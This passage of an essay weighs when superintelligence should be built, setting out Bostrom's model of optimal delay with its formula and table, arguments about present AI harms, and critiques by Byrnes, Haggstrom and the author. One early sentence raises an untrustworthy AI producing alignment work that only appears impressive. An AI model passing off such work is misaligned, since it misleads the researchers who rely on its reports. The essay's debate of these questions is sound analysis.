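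Others hope that later AI systems will do much of the safety research. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will. He thinks that by the time the new kind of AI could help with alignment, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier than solving alignment. An untrustworthy AI might also produce work that merely impressed people. Byrnes's objection is weaker if LLMs can do the research, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that more plausible than it was when he wrote.

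Another argument for waiting is that AI already harms people, for example through fraud, and that money and political attention devoted to a distant catastrophe can't be used to help them. The expected date matters to this argument because, on the 50-year view, the chance that no catastrophe happens during this year's budget is over 99 per cent, while victims of fraud need help now.

Even so, the expected loss from a distant catastrophe can be enormous. Ord notes that a 1 per cent chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. If the catastrophe in the 50-year example means extinction, the risk in the first year comes to about 57 million expected deaths. But these figures depend on probabilities that, for late AI, rest mostly on argument. They also don't show how many deaths an extra million dollars would prevent. It would be sensible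 to compare what additional money would achieve in each area. Some measures, such as requiring companies to report accidents, help with both.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Waiting for AI to become safer also leads to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal.

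His basic model counts only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which means about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching superintelligence immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching it if

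(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. Waiting another year makes a launch safer, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

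where *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The table applies this formula to three levels of risk.

| Risk falls each year by | Risk now 30% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 26 years |
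| 5% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 20 years |
| 10% | Wait 5 years | Wait 9 years | Wait 15 years |
| 50% | Wait 3 years | Wait 4 years | Wait 5 years |

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, somebody who shares Byrnes's 90 per cent estimate of the risk should want a substantial delay, though one that ends while the risk is still high. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch the AI is when the chance that it kills everyone has fallen to about 19 per cent.

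Discounting lengthens the best delay in this model, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life much more than the value of the next few decades. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the best delay rises from about nine years to eleven for a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, since impatient people would want to reach it sooner.

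In a fuller version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once developers have a system capable of AGI and can test it before release. This assumption often favours reaching such a system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On Byrnes's account, that pause may be impossible because too many groups could train the new AI. Hurrying would then shorten the time for preparation without gaining a safe period for testing.

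Bostrom doesn't treat the results as a policy recommendation. He leaves the question of how to count future generations to later work, and cites an earlier paper of his in which counting them could justify very long delays. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. He also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, which he thinks should come from a solid majority of the world's population.

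The model also leaves out how deaths are distributed. Bostrom says in a note that the risk can represent the expected share of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97 people in every 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years per person instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the 97 per cent threshold is a poor guide to acceptable risk, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

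For those who do accept Bostrom's assumptions, a late date is bad news and a reason to speed up AI research. At his death rate, about 70 per cent of the people now alive would die before 2075, Benson-Tilsen's median year for AGI. Benson-Tilsen wants to use the years until then to prepare. Bostrom allows that medicine might greatly slow ageing without advanced AI, which he thinks more plausible if AGI is decades away. That would bring the two positions closer, because people could wait much longer for a safer launch and still expect to be alive for it.
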